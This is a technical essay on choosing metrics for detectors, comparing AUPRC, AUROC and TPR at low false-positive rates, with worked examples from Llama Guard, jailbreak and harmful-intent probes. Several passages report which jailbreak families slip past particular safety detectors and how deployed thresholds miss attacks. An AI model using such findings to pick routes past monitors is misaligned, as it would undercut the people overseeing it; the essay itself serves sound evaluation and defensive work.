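Suppose a paper reports an AUPRC of 0.80 on a large test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The random baseline is then 0.50, the lift is 1.6 and the chance-corrected AUPRC is 0.60. By the inequality derived earlier, the AUROC is at most about 0.94. But the AUPRC and class counts don't determine the AUPRC at a prevalence of 5%. In the section on Llama Guard, two detectors both had an AUPRC of 0.945, which fell to 0.585 for one and 0.810 for the other after the same change in prevalence, so no formula that uses only the AUPRC and class counts can be right for both. Adding the AUROC would help to distinguish such detectors, but the two areas together still don't determine the whole curve.

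The lower limit from that section does apply, and here it is 0.17. Its formula is exact for the precision at a single threshold, but for an area it gives only the worst case, so it cannot be used to convert an AUPRC from one test set to another.

The direction of a change in AUPRC is sometimes enough to compare ranking between test sets without correcting for prevalence. In *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, one way of splitting the data raised the share of suspicious cases in the test sets from 2.3% to 3.2%. Higher prevalence raises AUPRC if the ROC curve stays the same, so any fall in AUPRC under that split had to come from worse ranking, while a rise could have come from the higher prevalence alone.

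A published precision-recall curve is much more useful than its area, because the precision at each threshold can be converted to a different prevalence. *Improved pathogenicity prediction for rare human missense variants*, a paper on detecting harmful genetic variants, converts each precision to the value expected with balanced classes, which is calibrated precision with a reference prevalence of 50%. The area under the converted curve can then be compared across test sets. Williams checked the same kind of conversion by using a detector's curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict its curve on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve.

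When precision is high, a small error in reading a value off a printed figure can become a large one after adjustment. Adjusting from 50% to 5% prevalence changes a precision of 0.99 to 0.84 and one of 0.98 to 0.72.

| Published alongside the class counts | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| AUPRC | Random baseline, lift, chance-corrected AUPRC, limits on AUROC and on AUPRC at another prevalence |
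| Precision and recall at one threshold | FPR, and precision at any prevalence, for that threshold |
| Full precision-recall or ROC curve | AUROC, and AUPRC at any prevalence |
| Score and label of every item | All of these, with confidence intervals |

Readers need the class counts for the first two rows and for a precision-recall curve, but they can convert a full ROC curve to any prevalence without them. Brabec and colleagues recommend that authors always report the class ratio with a precision-recall curve. To find out whether a particular kind of negative caused a lower score, a reader also needs to know which items are of that kind.

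## Is AUPRC the better metric when positives are rare?

Many papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare, usually on the grounds that AUROC makes detectors look too good. Most harms make up a small share of real traffic, so this advice would apply to nearly every safety detector. The choice of metric can also change which detector ranks higher on the same test set, as it did for two of the detectors of hijacked agents.

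### The case for AUPRC

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, say that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other. With 10,000 negatives, 100 extra false alarms raise the FPR by only 0.01, although they may outnumber the true alarms. Precision compares false alarms with true ones, so the same 100 false alarms lower it sharply. In their example of two cancer detection models, both ROC curves look nearly ideal and the models seem comparable, but the precision-recall curves show that one model is clearly better and that both have a lot of room for improvement.

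Saito and Rehmsmeier made the argument in more detail, using simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. Two of their simulated detectors have the same AUROC but make their mistakes at opposite ends of the ranking. The detector with good early retrieval fills the top with positives but scatters other positives all the way down. The detector with poor early retrieval mixes negatives into the top but leaves few positives near the bottom. The AUPRCs in the table follow from the score distributions they used.

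| Simulated detector | AUROC | AUPRC, equal classes | AUPRC, ten negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Poor early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

At one threshold, the detector with poor early retrieval catches 500 of the 1,000 positives. With 1,000 negatives, it also raises 160 false alarms, so its precision is 0.76. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600, and its precision is 0.24. Both cases fall at the same point on the ROC plot, so someone judging by the plot alone could easily mistake a poor result for a good one.

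That mistake is about presentation, because a reader who knows the prevalence can calculate the precision at any point on a ROC curve. The equal AUROCs are a more serious problem. A reader who has only the AUROC of 0.80 can't tell the two detectors apart, even if they know the prevalence.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. One test set had 819 real genes and 11,060 shuffled sequences, a prevalence of 6.9%. The other came from a roundworm genome and had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

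| Program | AUROC, shuffled | AUPRC, shuffled | AUROC, roundworm | AUPRC, roundworm | Lift, roundworm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 | 12.9 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 | 2.9 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 | 6.6 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.801 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 4.3 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.015 | 1.8 |

On the roundworm set, RNAmicro has the highest AUROC, but MiRFinder has twice its AUPRC. RNAmicro's results are also the best evidence in the table that AUROC can fail to reflect an important change in performance. Its AUROC rose slightly from the shuffled set to the roundworm set, while its AUPRC fell from 0.559 to 0.054. Lower prevalence explains only part of that fall. If RNAmicro's ROC curve had stayed the same, its AUPRC would have remained above 0.12, according to the lower limit derived for Llama Guard. The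 top of its ranking must therefore have got worse, even though its AUROC rose.

Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random on the roundworm set. That is true of their absolute precision, which is so low that a biologist would have to check dozens of candidates for each real gene. But the lifts run from 1.8 to 6.6, so these programs do separate the classes. On a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 1, a precision of 0.05 looks almost the same as a baseline of 0.008. Precision-recall plots can therefore mislead readers too, by making a weak detector look useless.

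### The metrics disagree only when the curves cross

Davis and Goadrich also proved that, on a fixed test set, one detector's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is never below the other's. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors differently only when their curves cross.

The proof compares the two detectors at the same recall, where they have caught the same number of positives. The detector with the lower FPR has raised fewer false alarms, so its precision is higher. The converse also holds, because higher precision at the same recall means fewer false alarms and therefore a lower FPR.

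AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors in opposite orders only if the detectors' curves cross, as they did for the two detectors of hijacked agents. Crossing doesn't guarantee a disagreement, since one detector may still score higher on both metrics. When the metrics do disagree, the choice between them depends on how much each part of the ranking should count.

Davis and Goadrich give an extreme example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while another has a higher AUROC (0.875) but an AUPRC of only 0.038.

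Two simple rankings come very close to these values. The "split" ranking puts ten positives at the top and spreads the other ten evenly among the 1,500 highest-scoring negatives. The "even" ranking spreads all 20 positives evenly among the 500 highest-scoring negatives. The table shows the average number of positives a review team would find with each ranking.

| Items reviewed | Split ranking | Even ranking |
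|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 312 | 12 | 12 |
| 520 | 13.4 | 20 |

A team that reviews fewer than about 312 items should choose the split ranking, which has the higher AUPRC, and one that reviews more should choose the even ranking, which has the higher AUROC. Since 312 items are 15% of the test set, and few teams could read 15% of a chatbot's traffic, AUPRC is the better metric here for most review teams. It would be the wrong metric for an automatic filter that passes suspicious items to a slower and more accurate detector, if that detector can handle a quarter of the traffic.

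### What one correction is worth

McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. They consider the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is swapping a positive with a negative ranked immediately above it. Each swap puts exactly one more positive-negative pair in the right order, so AUROC always rises by the same amount. According to their Theorem 2, AUPRC rises more when the swap is nearer the top of the ranking.

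In the earlier example of ten prompts, the positives were at ranks 1, 3 and 6, so the ranking had two such mistakes. Correcting either one raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. Swapping ranks 2 and 3 raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, but swapping ranks 5 and 6 raises it only to 0.76.

The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the negative is at rank i and the positive is just below it, and that k of the m positives are in the first i + 1 places. The swap changes the precision at that one positive from k/(i + 1) to k/i and leaves the others alone, so

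gain in average precision = k / (m · i · (i + 1)) = (precision before the swap) / (m · i).

This formula shows that Theorem 2 needs a condition that McDermott and colleagues don't state. The gain shrinks further down the ranking as long as precision doesn't rise, but it can grow if precision rises steeply. In a ranking of four negatives, four positives, one negative and one positive, correcting the mistake at ranks 4 and 5 raises the precision at the positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Correcting the mistake at ranks 9 and 10 raises the precision at that positive from 5/10 to 5/9, a gain of 0.056. The published proof accounts for the false alarm that the swap removes, but not for the matching drop in the share of items flagged. The exception arises in rankings with negatives at the top, such as detector A's. For most working detectors, precision falls as you go down the ranking, so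 the theorem holds.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on the intended use and not on class imbalance. They are right that AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking even when the classes are equal in size, but this weighting is much stronger when positives are rare. In the simulated detector with good early retrieval, the FPR at recall r is r⁴. With equal classes, a small reduction in FPR at a recall of 0.2 adds 9 times as much to AUPRC as the same reduction at a recall of 0.8. With ten negatives per positive, it adds 128 times as much.

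This would explain a result in *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compared how AUROC and AUPRC order methods for predicting missing connections in networks. In many cases the two orders agreed much less when the test set had ten negatives for each positive. The study recommends AUPRC as the first choice for a single summary number. The disagreement itself doesn't support that recommendation, because it shows that the metrics weight the ranking differently but not which weighting suits the people who will use the predictions.

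### When extra weight at the top is useful

People who review alerts usually start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time, so they don't see mistakes further down the list. McDermott and colleagues accept AUPRC for this kind of work, giving the example of a search for drug candidates in which only the most promising molecules go on to expensive laboratory tests.

They recommend AUROC when nobody has specified a use, because there is then no reason to prefer one correction to another. This is reasonable for a paper that introduces a general method, but weighting all corrections equally is not neutral. Half the width of a ROC plot covers FPRs above 0.5, where a detector flags more than half of all harmless items. Few people would run a safety detector there, yet improvements in that region raise AUROC as much as equal improvements elsewhere.

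They also recommend AUROC when missing a positive is very harmful, as in cancer screening. A screening programme has to use a low threshold, and AUPRC gives little weight to the positives that score near it. AUROC gives those positives more weight than AUPRC does, but no more than it gives other positives. Someone who needs to catch 95% of attacks would learn more from the number of false alarms at that recall than from either metric.

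### Groups with different prevalences

McDermott and colleagues think the most serious objection to AUPRC concerns fairness. Suppose a test set contains two groups of people, and positives are much rarer in one of them. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the detector is perfectly calibrated for the low-prevalence group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in that group with a score of 0.3 are positives. Under this assumption, as the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the probability that the correction that raises AUPRC most lies entirely within the other group approaches 1.

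A calibrated detector can't give high scores to many members of a low-prevalence group. If 1% of the group are positives, at most 2% of its members can score above 0.5, because more than half of those must be positives. The top of the ranking, where mistakes lower AUPRC most, therefore consists mostly of the high-prevalence group. A developer who keeps choosing the version with the highest AUPRC may end up improving the detector mainly for that group.

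Theorem 3 uses Theorem 2 to identify the most valuable correction, so it requires the same condition on precision. It is also a result about a limit and does not give a prevalence at which the effect becomes large. McDermott and colleagues list perfect calibration among the theorem's restrictive assumptions.

They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, they corrected 50 mistakes in a row. They chose mistakes at random to represent optimising for AUROC, and always chose the highest-scoring mistake to represent optimising for AUPRC. Choosing at random improved both groups about equally, while choosing the highest-scoring mistake favoured the group with 5% positives. This version illustrates the theorems more than it tests them, because the AUPRC rule comes from Theorem 2.

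The other version is a better test. At each of 25 steps, the researchers shuffled the ranking slightly in several random ways and kept the result with the highest AUROC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUROC again improved the ranking for both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved it for the group with 5% positives but lowered the AUROC of the group with 1%. Each group had only 100 members, so the group with 1% positives had about one positive in each simulated dataset. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 datasets, but larger groups would have given firmer evidence.

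They also used four real datasets, dividing the people in each by sex and by race.

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Groups | Higher prevalence | Lower prevalence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.81 |
| Adult | income above $50,000 | race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.02 |
| MIMIC | death in intensive care | race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.49 |
| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.32 |
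| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.31 |
| LSAC | passing the bar exam | race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.25 |
| MIMIC | death in intensive care | sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.05 |
| LSAC | passing the bar exam | sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.01 |

For each row, McDermott and colleagues trained many models with different settings. They measured how strongly each overall metric, AUPRC or AUROC, was associated with a higher AUROC for the high-prevalence group than for the other group. The results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalences. Where the prevalence ratio was larger, AUPRC favoured the high-prevalence group slightly more than AUROC did. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the strength of the effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002).

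That correlation fits Theorem 3, but its p-value overstates how certain it is, because the eight rows come from four datasets, each appearing twice. The experiment is mainly evidence about groups with different prevalences. Most of its outcomes aren't rare, so it provides little evidence about a detector whose positives make up 1% of traffic.

### Would pooled AUPRC favour common kinds of harm?

Safety test sets often pool several kinds of harm. Theorem 3 suggests that choosing a detector by its pooled AUPRC could favour the common kinds over the rare ones. This is an inference from the theorem, which McDermott and colleagues tested only on groups of people.

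The inference works best when each group has its own negatives. For instance, prompts about medicines include many harmless questions and a few harmful ones, while a collection of suspected jailbreaks may be mostly harmful. A calibrated detector would give most medical prompts low scores, so corrections among the suspected jailbreaks would raise pooled AUPRC more than corrections among the medical prompts. Languages and traffic sources could also form such groups. The theorem doesn't apply directly to categories such as "self-harm" or "criminal planning" if they divide only the positives and share the same harmless prompts.

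Both metrics can hide a detector's failure on a rare category, because AUROC and average precision are means over the positives and a category with few positives has little influence. In Llama Guard's dataset, roughly 90 of the 6,769 harmful prompts concern self-harm, while about 3,900 concern criminal planning. A detector that ranked all the self-harm prompts below every harmless prompt but was otherwise perfect would have a pooled AUROC of 0.987 and a pooled AUPRC of 0.993. The failure lowers AUPRC slightly less, but neither drop is large enough to notice. Separate scores for each category, like those in the Llama Guard paper, would make the failure obvious.

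### Two ways to make positives rarer

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues respond directly to Saito and Rehmsmeier. They simulated three detectors at prevalences of 1%, 10% and 50%. As expected, the AUPRCs changed with prevalence but the AUROCs didn't. They argue that people believe AUROC is inflated because they treat AUPRC as the true measure of performance and notice that AUROC doesn't fall when AUPRC does.

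They also repeated the simulation of good and poor early retrieval. The area under the ROC curve where the FPR is below 0.1 separates the two detectors and doesn't depend on prevalence. By the formulas for the two curves, the mean TPR in that region is 0.45 for good early retrieval and 0.18 for poor. Someone who cares about the top of the ranking can therefore use this partial area instead of AUPRC.

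Their own test case is a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Its AUROC was 0.89 and its AUPRC was 0.74, compared with 0.87 and 0.65 for a very simple method. The program's advantage was mostly at the top of the ranking, which AUPRC weights more heavily. A scarcity of positives doesn't explain why the AUROCs are so close, since more than a quarter of the items were positive.

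The same data can be used to argue for AUPRC, though Richardson and colleagues don't present them that way. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. Leaving out ToxicChat's easiest prompts can lower AUROC without changing average precision for the same reason. With or without the added copies, a reviewer working down from the highest score would see the same alerts in the same order until the last positive.

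Richardson and colleagues consider the higher AUROC correct because the average negative has indeed become easier to recognise. But a benchmark can become easier in this way without anyone intending it. Their example is models that predict where a species lives, which get a higher AUROC when researchers extend the map to places where the species obviously can't live. Padding a safety benchmark with greetings and recipes would also raise AUROC, and in this one situation AUPRC is the more stable metric.

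### Which metric is more likely to detect a real difference

In the antibody example, the gap in AUPRC is more than four times the gap in AUROC. A wider gap isn't necessarily stronger evidence that one detector is better, because AUPRC may also vary more from sample to sample.

Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of two classifiers when the data sets are imbalanced*, compared the metrics' statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference with a test set of a given size. AUPRC had a small advantage when prevalence was low and the classes were well separated. AUROC had slightly higher power when the classes were more equal in size or their separation was low or moderate. Neither advantage is large enough to decide which metric to use. A team comparing two strong detectors of rare attacks might need a slightly smaller test set with AUPRC, but this doesn't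 make AUPRC the right metric if the team cares about a different part of the ranking from the one it emphasizes.

### How the advice spread

McDermott and colleagues traced the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for mentions of both metrics, used two language models to narrow down the results, and checked the remaining papers by hand. Together with a manual search, this produced 424 papers that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

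The paper most often wrongly cited for the claim that AUPRC is the better metric was Davis and Goadrich, which 144 papers cited as a source. Davis and Goadrich recommend precision-recall curves for very unequal classes, but they never say that the area under the curve is the better summary. The distinction matters because readers can see every trade-off between precision and recall on a plot, but not in the area, which combines them using weights fixed in advance. Saito and Rehmsmeier come closer to the claim, since they use AUPRC values to support their argument, but their final recommendation is also about plots.

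The count shows how carelessly researchers have repeated the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Its truth depends on the mathematics and the intended use. McDermott and colleagues also answer the complaint that AUROC values are too high. Only the order of the values matters for choosing between detectors, and raising AUROC to a power would lower the values without changing their order. The tenth power of 0.95, for example, is 0.60. This answer doesn't help a reader who sees an AUROC of 0.95 and expects few false alarms. That reader needs the precision at a realistic prevalence, whichever metric was used to choose the detector.

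### Recent advice

The claim that AUPRC is better when positives are rare is still common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance and the precision-recall curve often more informative. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as having demonstrated that AUPRC is more informative. It adds that abundant normal samples may dominate AUROC, but they can't do so by their number alone. Hermary and colleagues state more accurately that AUROC gives neither class priority but doesn't reflect the absolute number of errors.

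Medical statisticians, by contrast, have defended AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They recommend reporting AUROC, a plot of how well predicted risks match observed ones, a plot of the predicted risks in each class, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit counts true alarms and subtracts false ones, with each false alarm weighted by the harm it does. If surgeons would accept nine unnecessary major operations to treat one cancer properly, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true one.

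One of their objections to AUPRC, that precision and recall ignore true negatives (harmless items the detector correctly doesn't flag), is weak. On a test set with known class counts, the number of true negatives follows from the number of false alarms, so the precision-recall curve contains the same information as the ROC curve. Their other objection is stronger. AUPRC mixes how well the scores separate the classes with how bad each kind of error is, and it weights the errors in a way that nobody chose. A team that knows how bad its false alarms are can put that weight directly into net benefit.

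*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes a contest that shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Eleven teams built detectors of early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. The test set had 3,232 images with cancerous or precancerous tissue and 23,176 without, a prevalence of 12%. To imitate routine check-ups, the organisers also drew 1,000 samples, each with 100 negatives for every positive.

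A team called IMSY had the highest AUROC in 60.4% of those samples. A team called UT had the highest AUPRC in 58.0% of them, and IMSY in almost none. On the full test set, however, IMSY also had the highest AUPRC, at 0.822. The samples kept all the negatives and drew the positives at random from the same images, so the change in prevalence was enough to change which team had the highest AUPRC.

Jaspers and colleagues consider neither AUPRC nor AUROC better in general, and they ranked the teams by precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the positives. IMSY also came first on that measure, with a precision of 0.320 on the full test set. At the lower prevalence, its median precision was 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for each true one. Jaspers and colleagues call it essential to report precision at the recall that doctors require, together with its uncertainty.

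## Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A deployed detector runs at one threshold. Many security researchers therefore argue that neither AUROC nor AUPRC, which both average over thresholds, should decide which detector to deploy. They instead set the FPR to the highest rate that users could tolerate and compare the detectors' TPRs at that rate. For jailbreak detectors, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a strict FPR for each family of attacks, with AUROC as a secondary measure of ranking.

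### Three measures of the low-FPR region

To find the TPR at 1% FPR, an evaluator sets the threshold so that at most 1% of the negatives score above it, then measures the share of positives that score above it. With 1,000 negatives, at most ten may exceed the threshold. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) points out that fixing the FPR gives a single decision rule, which an area under the curve does not.

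Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 to a chosen limit, or more generally between two FPRs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) credits it to McClish (1989). Papers scale this area differently. *Bayesian Graphical Models under Positivity Constraints* (2026) divides it by the FPR limit, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores half the limit. *Stemma* (2026), which tests whether one language model derives from another, uses McClish's scale, where a random ranking scores 0.5. The `max_fpr` option of scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* also returns a standardised area.

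In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues plot the ROC curve with the FPR on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10% and take the area under it. FPRs between 0.1% and 1% therefore count as much as those between 1% and 10%. They chose this measure because ordinary AUROC is unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR is too noisy.

The table shows these measures for the fixed ROC curve from the Llama Guard section, where FPR = r⁹ at recall r and the AUROC is 0.90.

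| Measure | Random scores | Fixed curve | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Partial AUROC up to 5% FPR, plain area | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| The same, divided by 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.65 | 1 |
| The same, on McClish's scale | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Logarithmic AUROC, 0.1% to 10% FPR | 0.02 | 0.61 | 1 |

A partial AUROC of 0.65 in one paper and 0.82 in another can describe the same ROC curve. These measures, like AUROC, do not depend on prevalence.

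### Where the argument comes from

The argument became prominent in research on membership inference, where an attacker guesses whether an item was in a model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, objected that papers reported accuracy, precision and recall but not the attacks' high FPRs. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, then proposed the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, as the main measure, alongside an ROC curve with logarithmic axes. They noted that other areas of computer security already used this approach.

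A thought experiment compares two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any person. Both have the same accuracy on a balanced test set, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy, and its AUROC is barely above 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues also tested a simple published attack that was right 60% of the time. Of the 1% of items it ranked as most likely to be training data, only 48% were. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. Like detector A, it put negatives at the top of its ranking. They preferred TPR and FPR to precision and recall because an attacker often doesn't know the prevalence.

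### Small differences in AUROC near 1

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built detectors that score a prompt by how far a model's internal activations point in a "harmful" direction. He fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using twelve small language models. One method takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Another adjusts that direction so that the harmful prompt scores higher in as many harmful-harmless pairs as possible, and a third uses angles. The table gives each method's average results over the twelve models, along with the results of four existing detectors on the same test prompts.

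| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Direction fitted to order pairs | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Direction fitted to angles | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0.304 |

The first two direction methods differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 0.091 in TPR. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such detectors look interchangeable on AUROC alone, and recommends also reporting at least one low-FPR measure. Google's detector ShieldGemma, for example, has a high AUROC of 0.939 but misses 70% of the harmful prompts at 1% FPR.

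The table is weaker evidence against using AUROC to choose a detector, because both columns rank the seven detectors in the same order. The contrast between the gains of 0.007 in AUROC and 0.091 in the share of prompts detected is also partly due to scale. The share of wrongly ordered pairs falls by 28%, from 0.025 to 0.018, and the share of missed prompts falls by 31%, from 0.294 to 0.203. The improvement does show in AUROC, but near the top of the scale, where readers tend to ignore small differences.

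### High AUROC with almost no detection

Tehabsim and colleagues report cases where AUROC misleads. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four chat models, against twelve families of published jailbreak prompts. The next table shows some results for one detector, MTK, with thresholds set for 5% FPR on real user prompts from ToxicChat.

| Chat model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR |
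|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 0.936 | 0.768 |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 0.114 |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 0.108 |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 0.124 |

On Llama-2, SAA has a slightly higher AUROC than PAIR but about a seventh of PAIR's TPR. If the scores of SAA prompts and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would imply a TPR of about 0.72.

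The TPR can be so low despite a high AUROC because AUROC = 1 − (mean FPR at the positives' scores). Suppose every attack prompt scores just below the top 8% of harmless prompts. The mean FPR is then 0.08 and the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. MTK's scores for SAA on Llama-2 cluster similarly, so its TPR rises from 0.114 to 1.000 as the FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%.

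The same formula shows when AUROC does guarantee detection. Let f be the FPR limit and t the TPR there. The missed positives, a share 1 − t of the total, each have an FPR of at least f at their scores, so 1 − AUROC is at least f(1 − t). Hence

t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f.

At a limit of 1%, WildGuard's AUROC of 0.998 guarantees a TPR of at least 0.80. An AUROC of 0.99 or less guarantees nothing.

The ranking of detectors by their average over the twelve attack families also changes. Windowed perplexity, a baseline in the table below, measures how improbable a prompt's text is.

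| Chat model | Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 1% FPR target | Mean TPR, 5% FPR target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 0.125 | 0.570 |
| Llama-2 | Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 0.171 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 |

On Llama-2, windowed perplexity has an AUROC barely above random but catches more attacks than MTK at the 1% FPR target. About half of its mean TPR at that target comes from SAA attacks, all of which it detects. On Llama-3, MTK is ahead at 5%, but the linear probe is far ahead at 1%. Readers can therefore use a fixed-FPR comparison to choose a detector only if the paper's FPR is close to the one they will use.

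Accuracy can also be high when the TPR at a low FPR is poor. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned a language model as a safety detector and tested it with and without written reasoning before its verdict. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut the TPR at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. It pushed most scores close to 0 or 1. Wrongly flagged harmless texts also scored close to 1, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate them from harmful texts. At its default threshold, the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of harmless texts.

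A detector can have a higher FPR when a second detector checks the prompts it flags, because the second can clear the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues used detectors that need little compute to decide which prompts a more compute-intensive one should examine. The best of these cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

### A threshold set on the wrong harmless prompts

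A paper's TPR at 1% FPR usually comes from a threshold chosen on the test set's own negatives. A team deploying the detector has to choose the threshold beforehand, on other data, so the FPR in deployment may differ from the target.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, so that 5% of such prompts would score above them. On ToxicChat's harmless prompts, MTK's actual FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Chance variation in a sample of 200 prompts could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but not these values. Across all the detectors, including windowed perplexity, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations on WildChat, a second collection of real user prompts.

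Dolly prompts get lower scores than real user prompts, so a larger sample from Dolly wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold. MTK and the linear probe use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may contribute to the lower scores.

Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat lowered its FPR there to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but made it miss more attacks. On Llama-2, its mean TPR fell from 0.965 to 0.570. The threshold that gave the higher TPR had also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

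### How few negatives decide the result

An FPR of 0.1% allows one false positive in a test set with 1,000 negatives. If the evaluator sets the threshold so that exactly one negative exceeds it, the detector's true FPR at that threshold could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.56%. On the fixed ROC curve, the TPR is 0.40 at the lower rate and 0.56 at the higher. Even a detector with no false positives among 1,000 negatives could have a true FPR of 0.3%.

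An evaluator needs roughly 100 false positives to measure an FPR to within 20% of its value. That takes 10,000 negatives at an FPR of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%. Llorente-Saguer's test set has 750 negatives, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to 7.5 false positives. He interpolates between the neighbouring points on the curve, whereas *Stemma* takes the highest TPR at which the FPR doesn't exceed the limit. The two rules can give different results for the same scores.

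Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, report a more extreme case, in which one test set has only 40 harmless prompts and a single false positive means an FPR of 2.5%. Over three random splits of the data, a detector that counts words had a mean TPR at 1% FPR of 0.276, with a standard deviation of 0.230. Its AUROC varied much less, with a mean of 0.896 and a standard deviation of 0.016. With so few harmless prompts, AUROC is more reliable even for someone who cares only about low FPRs.

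A logarithmic axis reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. With 50 negatives, an FPR below 2% means no false positives, so without interpolation the single highest-scoring negative determines the curve over 65% of an axis from 0.1% to 10%.

Like AUROC, low-FPR measures depend on the kind of negatives used. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested one probe for requests about chemical weapons against several sets of harmless text, with the same 895 positives each time. On Llama 3.1, the probe's logarithmic AUROC was 0.999 against science exam questions, 0.876 against ordinary chatbot conversations and 0.680 against harmless conversations about chemistry.

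### From an operating point to precision

Given a TPR and an FPR, a reader can calculate precision at any prevalence with the formula from the first section. Suppose a paper reports a TPR of 80% at 1% FPR, and the reader's system receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful. The detector flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so precision is 800/1,790, or 45%. If only 0.1% are harmful, it flags 80 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, and precision is 7%.

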